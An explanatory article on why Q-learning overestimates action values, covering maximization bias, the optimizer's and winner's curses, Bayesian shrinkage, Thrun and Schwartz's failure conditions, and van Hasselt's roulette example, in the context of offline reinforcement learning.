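# Overestimated action values in Q-learning and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

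## What does Q-learning estimate, and where does the maximum enter?

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and in the 2010s a version with a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the screen image alone. The algorithm estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the estimates contain errors, choosing the highest one tends to select an estimate that is too high. Thrun and Schwartz first investigated this overestimation in 1993, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016). It is a particular problem in offline reinforcement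 learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot check an estimate by trying the action. One family of remedies, called pessimism, lowers the estimates wherever data are scarce.

### Action values

At each time step the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. Both the reward and the next state may be random. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions. A policy, written $\pi$, assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward function defines what the agent should do, while the learning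 algorithm determines how to do it.

The agent aims for a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. According to *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), this factor can be part of the problem itself, if early rewards really are worth more, or a mathematical convenience that keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends.

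The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return after taking a particular action in a particular state and following a given policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\,\right]$$

The first action need not be one that $\pi$ would choose. This makes the action value useful for evaluating what would happen if the agent took any given action once and then returned to following $\pi$.

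Q-learning aims at the action values of the best possible policy, written $Q^*$. These satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over chance in the reward and the next state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, acknowledge that this kind of definition might look circular, since optimal values appear on both sides. It nevertheless has exactly one solution. If the right-hand side is applied to any two guesses at the full set of action values, the largest gap between them becomes at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeating the operation therefore moves every starting guess towards the same solution, $Q^*$.

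An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state. It does not need a model of where each action leads.

### One update, two maxima

The agent cannot compute the expectation in the Bellman equation, because it does not know the probabilities. Q-learning substitutes a single observed step for the average. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent revises its estimate:

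$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The training target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards this target. With a small $\alpha$, the estimate averages over many lucky and unlucky steps, but learning is slow.

A maximum enters this procedure at two points:

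- **In the training target.** The value of the next state is the highest estimate among the actions available there.
- **In the choice of action.** The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate in every state. In practice the agent usually follows an "ε-greedy" version, which takes a random action with a small probability ε so that it keeps trying the alternatives.

The two are independent. An agent could act wholly at random, never consulting its estimates, and the maximum would still sit in every target it trained on. The maximum in the target also does two jobs at once, as van Hasselt and colleagues show by writing it out in full:

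$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

The inner expression selects an action and the outer one reads off its value, both from the same set of estimates.

To illustrate the update, suppose a cleaning robot has two states, Low (battery nearly flat) and Charged. In Low, it can recharge or clean feebly. In Charged, it can wait or clean properly, which drains the battery. The robot is partway through learning, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

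| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal value $Q^*$ | Current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | recharge | 0 | Charged | 4 | 2 |
| Low | clean | 1 | Low | 3 | 2.2 |
| Charged | clean | 6 | Low | 8 | 6 |
| Charged | wait | 0 | Charged | 4 | 5 |

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation. For instance, recharging earns nothing now and leads to a state worth 8, so its value is $0 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4$. The robot does not know these values, and by its current estimates the greedy action in Low is to clean (2.2 against 2). If the random part of its policy makes it recharge instead, it receives 0 and arrives in Charged, where its estimates are 6 and 5. The target is $0 + 0.5 \times \max(6, 5) = 3$, and the estimate for recharging moves halfway there, from 2 to 2.5. This exceeds 2.2, so the greedy action in Low is now to recharge. The maximum in the target has changed the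 estimate for recharging, and therefore which action has the maximum estimate when the robot chooses greedily.

Using one estimate to train another in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to run the policy to the end of the task, add up the rewards, and average the totals over several runs. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step before the final outcome is known. The drawback is that the agent learns from estimates that may be poor, like the 6 in the calculation above, where the true value is 8.

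In the simplest setting such errors eventually disappear. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and receives bounded rewards. The learning rates for each pair must also shrink at the right pace, so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The proof doesn't guarantee good estimates after a finite amount of experience, which is all that a practical agent has.

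### Neural networks and DQN

A table with one entry per state and action works for the robot but is impractical for a video game, where the state is a screen image and the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same one twice. Practitioners therefore replace the table with a function $Q(s,a;\theta)$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, that gives an estimate for any state, including new ones. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target.

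The network generalizes, so experience in one state informs the estimates in similar states. But an update meant for one state also shifts the values of many others, including values used in the targets. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the shrinking-gap argument no longer guarantees convergence under these conditions, and that errors can spread from one part of the state space to another. Q-learning can diverge even when a linear regression replaces the network.

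The deep Q-network (DQN), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), is the best-known attempt to make the combination stable. In the later configuration that van Hasselt and colleagues used, a network of about 1.5 million parameters takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs a value for every possible action, so a single pass through the network gives all the values needed to find the maximum. Training on one game took 200 million frames, or roughly a week on one graphics processor.

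DQN adds two devices to Q-learning. One is the replay buffer, a store of recent steps, each recorded as state, action, reward and next state. Each update uses a small random sample from this store in place of the latest step alone. Consecutive frames of a game resemble one another closely, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains that mixing older and newer experience breaks up that correlation and also lets the agent learn more than once from a rare event. The other device is the target network, a second copy of the network with parameters $\theta^-$ that supplies the values in the target:

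$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The copy stays frozen for a set number of updates, perhaps a thousand, and then takes on the current parameters. Between these changes, the network trains toward a fixed target instead of one that moves with every update. Neither technique removes the maximum, and both fall outside the assumptions of the convergence proofs. But Levine and colleagues cite evidence that large networks tend to make the method converge in practice.

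### Actor-critic methods

DQN can compare the values of all its actions because an Atari game has only a handful. A robot arm has a continuous range of torques for every joint, so finding the highest-valued action is itself an optimization problem, which Q-learning would have to solve every time it computed a target or chose an action.

Actor-critic methods train a second function to do the searching. The critic estimates action values, as before. The actor is a policy with its own parameters that outputs an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. Training alternates between the two. The critic learns the action values of the current actor, with a target that contains the actor's choice in the next state where Q-learning has the maximum:

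$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Then a small update to the actor's parameters makes actions with high critic values more likely. In Levine and colleagues' generic version, this step takes only states from the replay buffer and samples new actions from the actor. The critic's estimate is the only evidence of how good those actions are.

These formulas contain no explicit maximum, but training shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, and the critic's next targets use the actor's actions. If each phase ran to completion, with an exact critic and an actor that always chose the action with the highest estimated value, the procedure would be policy iteration, a classical method that improves the policy step by step until it is optimal. An actor-critic method therefore approximates the maximum gradually, and a trained actor can select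 actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as the explicit maximum does in Q-learning.

### Where the data come from

The behaviour policy is the policy that collects the experience, and it may differ from the policy the agent is learning about. On-policy methods evaluate or improve the same policy that gathers the data. One example is Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If the robot above waited after recharging, Sarsa's target would be $0 + 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. Q-learning's target stays at 3 whatever the robot does next, because it uses the highest estimated action value.

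Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about the greedy policy from data that another policy produced. Off-policy methods can reuse old experience, so they work well with a replay buffer. Most still collect new data as they learn, so the agent eventually tries the actions it rates highly.

In offline reinforcement learning (called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps without interacting with the environment, and acts only when training is over. The behaviour policy may be a mixture of several policies, and nobody needs to know exactly what it was. This approach is appealing in medicine, one of the examples that Levine and colleagues give, because hospitals hold long records of treatments that physicians chose, while letting a half-trained program experiment on patients would be unacceptable. Any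 off-policy algorithm can in principle run this way. Q-learning can do so by filling the replay buffer with the dataset and collecting no new steps, but the results are often poor, in large part because of the maximum.

Behaviour cloning learns from a fixed dataset without taking a maximum. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state. It estimates no action values, so it can't overestimate them, but because it ignores rewards, it has no way to tell good recorded actions from bad ones.

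A cloned policy can make many mistakes even when every demonstrated action is optimal. Levine and colleagues cite a result of Ross and colleagues for a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over a task of $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could instead gather states by following its own policy and obtain the right action for each, the bound would grow only with $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants. They differ because one mistake can carry the policy into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has learned nothing and may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

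Doing better than the recorded behaviour requires judging which actions are better, and the methods above do this using estimated action values. The Bellman equation takes its maximum over $Q^*$, but the agent only has $Q$, which is an estimate. If the robot's estimate for waiting while charged were 10, six above the true value, the target for recharging would be 5, which is more than recharging can ever be worth. This could happen even if the robot had never waited. If the same estimate were six too low, at −2, it would not be the maximum, and the target would stay at 3.

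## Why is the largest of several noisy estimates too high?

In the robot example, an estimate six too high raised the training target, while one six too low left it unchanged. The same asymmetry arises whenever an agent picks the highest estimate, even in a single decision with no later steps. Suppose an agent must choose among $n$ options with true values $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, but knows only the estimates $V_1, \dots, V_n$. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low on a given occasion but equals the true value on average. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate and expects to receive that amount.

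The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the maximum of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[V_i] \;=\; \max_i \mu_i$$

The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best option, so its average can't be below the average of that estimate, which is the best option's true value. The average of the highest estimate is above that true value whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than the best one.

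For example, suppose two options are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain at least one +1, so the higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 once. Its average is therefore 0.5, although each estimate on its own averages 0.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where consultants rank a client's alternatives by estimated value. They credit Brown (1974) in finance and Harrison and March (1984) in management with noticing it earlier. In reinforcement learning, the overestimation that comes from using the same noisy estimates to choose an action and to value it is called maximization bias.

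*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case. Three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is negative only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, and its average is 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, a decision maker who picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so it would be 17 if the standard deviation were 20.

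A related effect, the winner's curse, occurs in auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil lease, the highest bid tends to come from a company that has overestimated the oil, so the winner may pay more than the lease is worth. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment with 48 sealed-bid auctions of jars, each worth \$8, in which the bidders did not know the value. Their estimates averaged \$5.13, but the winning bids averaged \$10.01. The winner can therefore overpay even when the bidders underestimate the value on average. The winner's curse involves rival bidders who estimate the value of one object, whereas the optimizer's curse affects a single decision maker who compares different options.

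### More options, more bias

The size of the bias depends on the number of options and the distribution of the errors. An exact formula is available when $n$ options have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniform on an interval $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. Rescale each error to run from 0 to 1. The largest of the $n$ rescaled errors is below $u$ only if all of them are, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the largest is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$, and its average is

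$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Returning to the original scale means multiplying by $2\varepsilon$ and subtracting $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] - \mu \;=\; \frac{2\varepsilon n}{n+1} - \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The bias is zero with one option, a third of $\varepsilon$ with two, and approaches $\varepsilon$, the largest possible error, as the number of options grows. Van Hasselt and colleagues trace the formula's use in Q-learning to Thrun and Schwartz, who showed that such errors inflate each training target by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ for $n$ actions.

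Normal errors have no largest possible value, so the bias grows without limit as options are added, but it grows slowly. For $n$ options whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, it never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is less than $5.3\sigma$ even for a million options. The table compares the two distributions for options of equal true value. The normal figures up to ten options are Smith and Winkler's. The last normal figure comes from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

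| Number of options | Uniform errors, in units of $\varepsilon$ | Uniform errors, in standard deviations | Normal errors, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 1.62 | about 2 |

The shape of the error distribution hardly matters with a handful of options, but with 30 the highest estimate depends mostly on how extreme the rare large errors are.

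### Errors that are dependent, or not random at all

These calculations assume independent errors, but real estimates often share a source of error. For example, two plans for developing an oil field may both rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the errors in the example with estimates of +1 and −1 were perfectly positively correlated, both estimates would be +1 or both would be −1, so the higher one would average zero. The bias would vanish because an error common to all options can't favour one over another. If the errors were perfectly negatively correlated, exactly one estimate would be +1 each time, and the bias would double to 1.

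Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a lower bound that needs no assumption about independence. Let a state have $m \ge 2$ actions with equal true values, and let the estimates have errors $e_1, \dots, e_m$ that sum to zero and have a mean square of $C > 0$. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

This is a statement about every such set of errors, not an average over many. If the errors sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one must be positive. The bound puts a minimum on the largest. To prove it, call the largest error $M$. No error exceeds $M$, and because they all sum to zero, none can be below $-(m-1)M$. Both factors in the following product are therefore non-negative for every action:

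$$(M - e_i)\big(e_i + (m-1)M\big) \ge 0$$

We multiply this out and add up the results for all $m$ actions. The terms linear in $e_i$ cancel because the errors sum to zero, leaving $m(m-1)M^2 \ge \sum_i e_i^2 = mC$. Dividing by $m(m-1)$ and taking the square root gives the bound.

With five actions and $C = 1$, the minimum is 0.5, reached when four errors are +0.5 and one is −2. The bound shrinks as actions are added, while the overestimates in the table grow, because the bound describes the most favourable pattern of errors, in which one large underestimate balances many small overestimates. Errors rarely follow that pattern, and in the paper's simulation with independent normal errors, the overestimate grows with the number of actions. The bound also depends on the errors summing to zero. If every estimate were too low, the highest could be too low as well.

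Van Hasselt and colleagues also demonstrated the effect without randomness. They took ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state, and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a sample of states. The curves differed only because each action had a different set of sampled states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched all their sample points but were less accurate between them, and the overestimation grew. A neural network trained on limited experience can make errors of this kind even in a deterministic game.

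### An inflated forecast and a worse choice

When all options are equally good, the agent loses nothing by its choice, however disappointing the outcome. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and that the decision may still be the best one available.

Smith and Winkler examined three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. A simulation error made the expected disappointment figures in their 2006 article wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When $\Delta = 1.0$, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the printed 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When $\Delta = 2.0$, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 and the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time. Wider gaps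 help because errors of the same size are less likely to reverse the order of the options.

The 0.22 seems to be the average gap between the highest estimate and the best option's true value, not the decision maker's disappointment. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, and the best option is worth 1.0. But she sometimes picks one of the other two options, so the option she gets is worth only about 0.68 on average. Her average disappointment is the difference between 1.22 and 0.68, or about 0.54.

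Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these quantities in a study of companies that run randomized experiments and adopt the most successful version. If $k$ is the chosen option, then

$$\underbrace{V_k - \mu_k}_{\text{disappointment}} \;=\; \underbrace{V_k - \max_i \mu_i}_{\text{excess over the best value}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_i \mu_i - \mu_k}_{\text{regret}}$$

In the example this is $0.54 = 0.22 + 0.32$. Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option, and it depends only on which option the agent picks, not on how much it expects to receive. In Q-learning, the training target is supposed to contain the highest true value in the next state, so the excess of 0.22 would be the error in the maximum. The greedy policy would lose 0.32, the regret, by acting on these estimates.

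Some regret is unavoidable with imperfect information. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the options, and their estimates have normal errors of the same size, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. In simulations of experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the treatment with the higher observed average gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. Methods that made the forecast more accurate did not improve the choice.

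This changes when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the agent's estimate of it is exact. Four others are worth 0, but the agent estimates each at +3 or −3 with equal probability. The agent chooses the good option only if all four of the other estimates are −3, which happens one time in sixteen, so it earns about 0.06 on average, less than the 0.2 it would get by choosing at random.

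If the good option's estimate is instead as unreliable as the rest, it is either 4 or −2. It is the highest whenever it is 4, and also when it is −2 and all the others are −3, so the agent now chooses correctly 53% of the time. Making one estimate less reliable has improved the decision because the good option can now be overestimated too. The expected disappointment is about 2.81 in both versions, so we can learn little about the quality of the choice from its size alone.

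In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the same problem for a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programmes and 200 for the other half, which were no better on average. A programme from the noisier half had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the noisier half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

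### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about a value, and to combine it with what the decision maker believed beforehand. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values, and uses Bayes' rule to update it. If the prior for option $i$ is normal with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\tau_i$, and its estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

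$$\hat{v}_i = \alpha_i V_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,m_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_i^2/\tau_i^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is close to 1 for a reliable estimate and close to 0 for a poor one. In titotal's simulation, where the prior mean is zero, the weight is 0.8 for the well-measured programmes and 0.2 for the noisy ones. An estimate of 250 lives for a well-measured programme becomes 200, and an estimate of 600 for a noisy one becomes 120, so the well-measured programme now ranks higher. After this adjustment, the evaluator chose from the well-measured half 90% of the time. It chose from the correct half in 75% of runs, compared with about 30% using the raw ranking.

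If all options have the same prior and the same error size, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, so it corrects the forecast without changing which option is chosen.

The expected disappointment disappears because the adjusted estimates are averages of a different kind. The original estimates are unbiased for fixed true values: if someone repeated the whole analysis many times for the same options, the errors would cancel out. But the decision maker has one set of estimates and doesn't know the true values. The revised estimate $\hat{v}_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given all the estimates she has, $\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V]$. Once those are known, the option $k$ with the highest revised estimate is fixed too, and

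$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k - \hat{v}_k \mid V] = \hat{v}_k - \hat{v}_k = 0$$

Choosing the option with the highest revised estimate introduces no further bias, because the revised estimates already account for the evidence that determined the choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also proves that choices made this way are at least as good on average as choices from the raw estimates. An option's revised estimate is its expected true value given the evidence, so no other option has a higher expected true value than the chosen one. This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds on average.

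Both results depend on the prior matching the distribution of the true values. In the charity simulation, an evaluator who believed the true effects had a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100 would give the noisy estimates a weight of 0.5. The estimate of 600 would shrink to 300 instead of the correct 120, and the noisy programme would rank first again. As the prior gets wider, the weights approach 1 and the procedure approaches simply picking the highest raw estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that too wide a prior is the more likely mistake, because people who know little tend to choose a prior wider than the true distribution, so some disappointment remains.

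Finding a suitable prior is difficult because nobody observes the true values directly. The spread of the estimates combines real differences with errors, so it doesn't show how much of each there is. One approach is a hierarchical prior, which treats the typical value of the options as unknown too. Each estimate then shrinks towards a mixture of the decision maker's initial guess and the average of all the estimates. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the same data determine the selection. Their method, designed for online experiments at Meta, gives each experiment a separate shrinkage factor to reduce this sensitivity.

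An agent could avoid needing a prior by choosing with one set of estimates and valuing the choice with another, independent set, or by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. Subtracting a margin still requires the agent to know how unreliable each estimate is, and ordinary Q-learning doesn't provide this. Its table or network gives only one number for each action, whether it is based on thousands of observations or none.

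## How does the error grow through repeated updates, and when does it ruin the policy?

If the errors are uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest of $n$ estimates for equally good actions is too high by $c = \varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. Unlike a one-off decision, Q-learning uses this highest estimate to update the estimate for an earlier action, so the error enters that estimate too and can then enter the next maximum.

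The simplest case is a single state with $n$ actions that all earn nothing and lead straight back to it, so every action is worth 0. Suppose the learned values all equal $q$, and the function approximator adds new random errors whenever the agent reads them. The maximum then averages $q + c$, and the average training target is $\gamma(q + c)$. If $q$ starts at 0 and each round of updates moves it all the way to this average, then after $k$ rounds it equals

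$$\gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^k c \;=\; \frac{\gamma c\,(1-\gamma^k)}{1-\gamma}$$

The growth stops at the fixed point, where an update no longer changes the value:

$$q = \gamma(q + c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias $c$ in each maximum is about 0.067. The estimate reaches 0.63 after 10 rounds and 4.2 after 100, and settles at 6.6, although no single error exceeds 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would settle at 0.6. These figures depend on the errors never shrinking, which is plausible for a network too small to represent the values exactly. In a table, more observations would gradually average the errors away.

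Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured how the discount factor affects overestimation. One of their tasks is a 3×3 grid in which every step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the best action at the start has a true value of about 0.36, and Q-learning overestimated it by 14.4. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the overestimate was only 1.25, about 11.5 times smaller. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 12.7 times smaller at the lower setting. The close match may be partly luck, because the discount factor also affects how noisy the estimates are.

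Wagenbach and Sabatelli found a larger effect when a DQN agent learned to balance a pole on a cart. With $\gamma = 0.999$, its estimate at the start exceeded the true value of about 181 by 1,459. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.97 reduced the excess to 3.5, and the agent balanced the pole just as well. The results are preliminary, and they warn that a lower discount factor can prevent Q-learning from finding the best policy.

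### When the values stop pointing to the goal

An estimate of 6.6 for a worthless action does no harm if the estimates for all the alternatives are equally inflated. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the inflation would make the agent choose badly. With the same uniform errors, the average bias in a training target ranges from zero, when one action is clearly the best, to $\gamma c$, when all are equally good. They expected the bias to be close to $\gamma c$ in robot navigation, because many movements lead to places of similar value, and close to zero in board games, because few moves are good.

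In their analysis, actions have predictable effects and the only reward is 1, received on entering the goal. On the shortest path, the correct action value is therefore 1 for the final step, $\gamma$ for the step before it, $\gamma^2$ for the one before that, and so on. For the agent to follow this path, the estimated values must not fall as it gets closer to the goal. If they do, a step away from the goal can look better than a step towards it.

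Theorem 1 assumes that every update along the path adds the full bias. The final step has value 1, and the estimate for each earlier step is $\gamma$ times the sum of the following estimate and $c$. The step before last therefore gets $\gamma(1+c)$. If this is more than 1, the order is wrong there, and the same algebra shows that it is wrong all along the path. Q-learning should therefore fail when

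$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

This is equivalent to $\gamma c/(1-\gamma) > 1$, so learning fails when the overestimate at the fixed point exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five actions, the threshold is $\gamma = 0.9375$. The table shows the values on either side of this threshold.

| Steps before the final one | Correct, $\gamma=0.9$ | Estimated, $\gamma=0.9$ | Correct, $\gamma=0.99$ | Estimated, $\gamma=0.99$ |
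|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 3.21 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates are far too high for states far from the goal, but they still rise towards it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they rise with distance from the goal, so an agent following them would move away from it.

The other two theorems assume that the agent has learned every value on a path of $L$ steps correctly, except the one for the starting state. The correct values of the first two steps differ by $\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L$. An update that inflates the value of the first step by more than this reverses their order, so by Theorem 3 Q-learning should fail if

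$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} < \gamma c$$

A discount factor close to 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal, while a low one makes all values far from the goal almost zero. Either way, a small error can reverse the order. The difference is largest relative to the bias when $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$. Substituting this value gives Theorem 2, a limit on the error that no choice of discount factor can avoid. Q-learning should fail if

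$$\varepsilon > \frac{n+1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{(L-2)^{L-2}}{(L-1)^{L-1}}$$

For a path of 60 steps with five actions, the errors must stay below 0.00943, which is less than 1% of the reward. For 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.00055. If the errors are as large as 0.025, the longest path that could work has 23 steps, and it requires a discount factor between about 0.944 and 0.964.

The problem is worse when most of the values are right, because an inflated starting value then stands out more. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent in the table, whose later values are also inflated, keeps the correct order on a path of any length. If only the starting value were inflated, the order would already be wrong on a path of six steps.

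These predictions concern average estimates under unfavourable assumptions, so they don't imply that every run must fail. Thrun and Schwartz tested them with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It sensed the distance and direction of both, chose among five movements, and received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. They trained it with six kinds of function approximator. The best one stored past examples and fitted local polynomials to them, but it failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$, the highest discount factor they tried. Two of the neural networks never did better than chance. Another performed moderately well for a narrow range of discount factors, but its estimates were often too high by 10 or more, even though no true value could exceed 1.

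The failure at high discount factors fits the theorems, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Thrun and Schwartz did not compare the algorithm with a version free of overestimation, and a high discount factor can also make learning harder in other ways. They suggested several remedies, including training the approximator to predict low values where data are sparse, an early form of pessimism.

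### Roulette

In the theorems, the overestimates come from the function approximator, but van Hasselt showed that random rewards can cause large overestimates even when the action values are stored in a table. In his example, a roulette player can choose among 170 different \$1 bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and afterwards the player faces the same choice again. Walking away ends the game and is worth \$0, so it is the best action.

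Each trial updated the values of all 171 actions, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The learning rate was $1/n$ on the $n$th update, which satisfies the conditions of the convergence proof. After 100,000 trials, or about 17 million updates, Q-learning's estimates for the value of each bet were all between \$22.63 and \$22.67, so a greedy player using them would never leave the table.

The estimates differ by only four cents, so by this time the maximum adds almost no new error, and most of the overestimate must come from early in training. After one trial, each estimate is the result of a single spin. A winning bet on one number pays \$36, so some of the 170 estimates are likely to be very high. Every bet leads back to the same state, so each bet's next target includes 95% of the highest estimate.

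We can also work out why the error takes so long to disappear. Once the bets have nearly equal values, the maximum is about the same as their common value $q$, and the average update is

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{1}{n}\big(-0.053 + 0.95\,q - q\big) = q - \frac{0.05\,q + 0.053}{n}$$

Each update would correct only 5% of the old error, and the learning rate makes the change smaller still. At $q = 22.65$ and $n = 100{,}000$, another trial lowers the estimate by about a thousandth of a cent. Convergence is guaranteed, but it is too slow to help any player, because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.05}$ and halving it would take about a million times as many trials.

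A learning rate of $1/n^{0.8}$ falls more slowly, so the early targets lose their influence sooner. It reduced the estimates to between \$9.58 and \$9.64, still far too high for the player to leave. Van Hasselt's own method, double Q-learning, approached the correct values much faster.

### Uniform and uneven overestimation

Adding \$22 to the value of every action would not have changed the player's choice. The problem was that only the bets were overestimated. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no estimate of the next state's value that could introduce an error.

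*ADDQ* (2025), which proposes a variant of double Q-learning, cites an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook that shows the same thing with only two decisions. In state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, which has many actions. Each of them ends the episode with a normally distributed reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1, so going right is always the better choice.

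Suppose B has ten actions, and the agent has tried each once and recorded the reward. The highest of ten such rewards is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best action in B appears to be worth about 1.44. Bootstrapping passes this value back to A, where left now looks much better than right.

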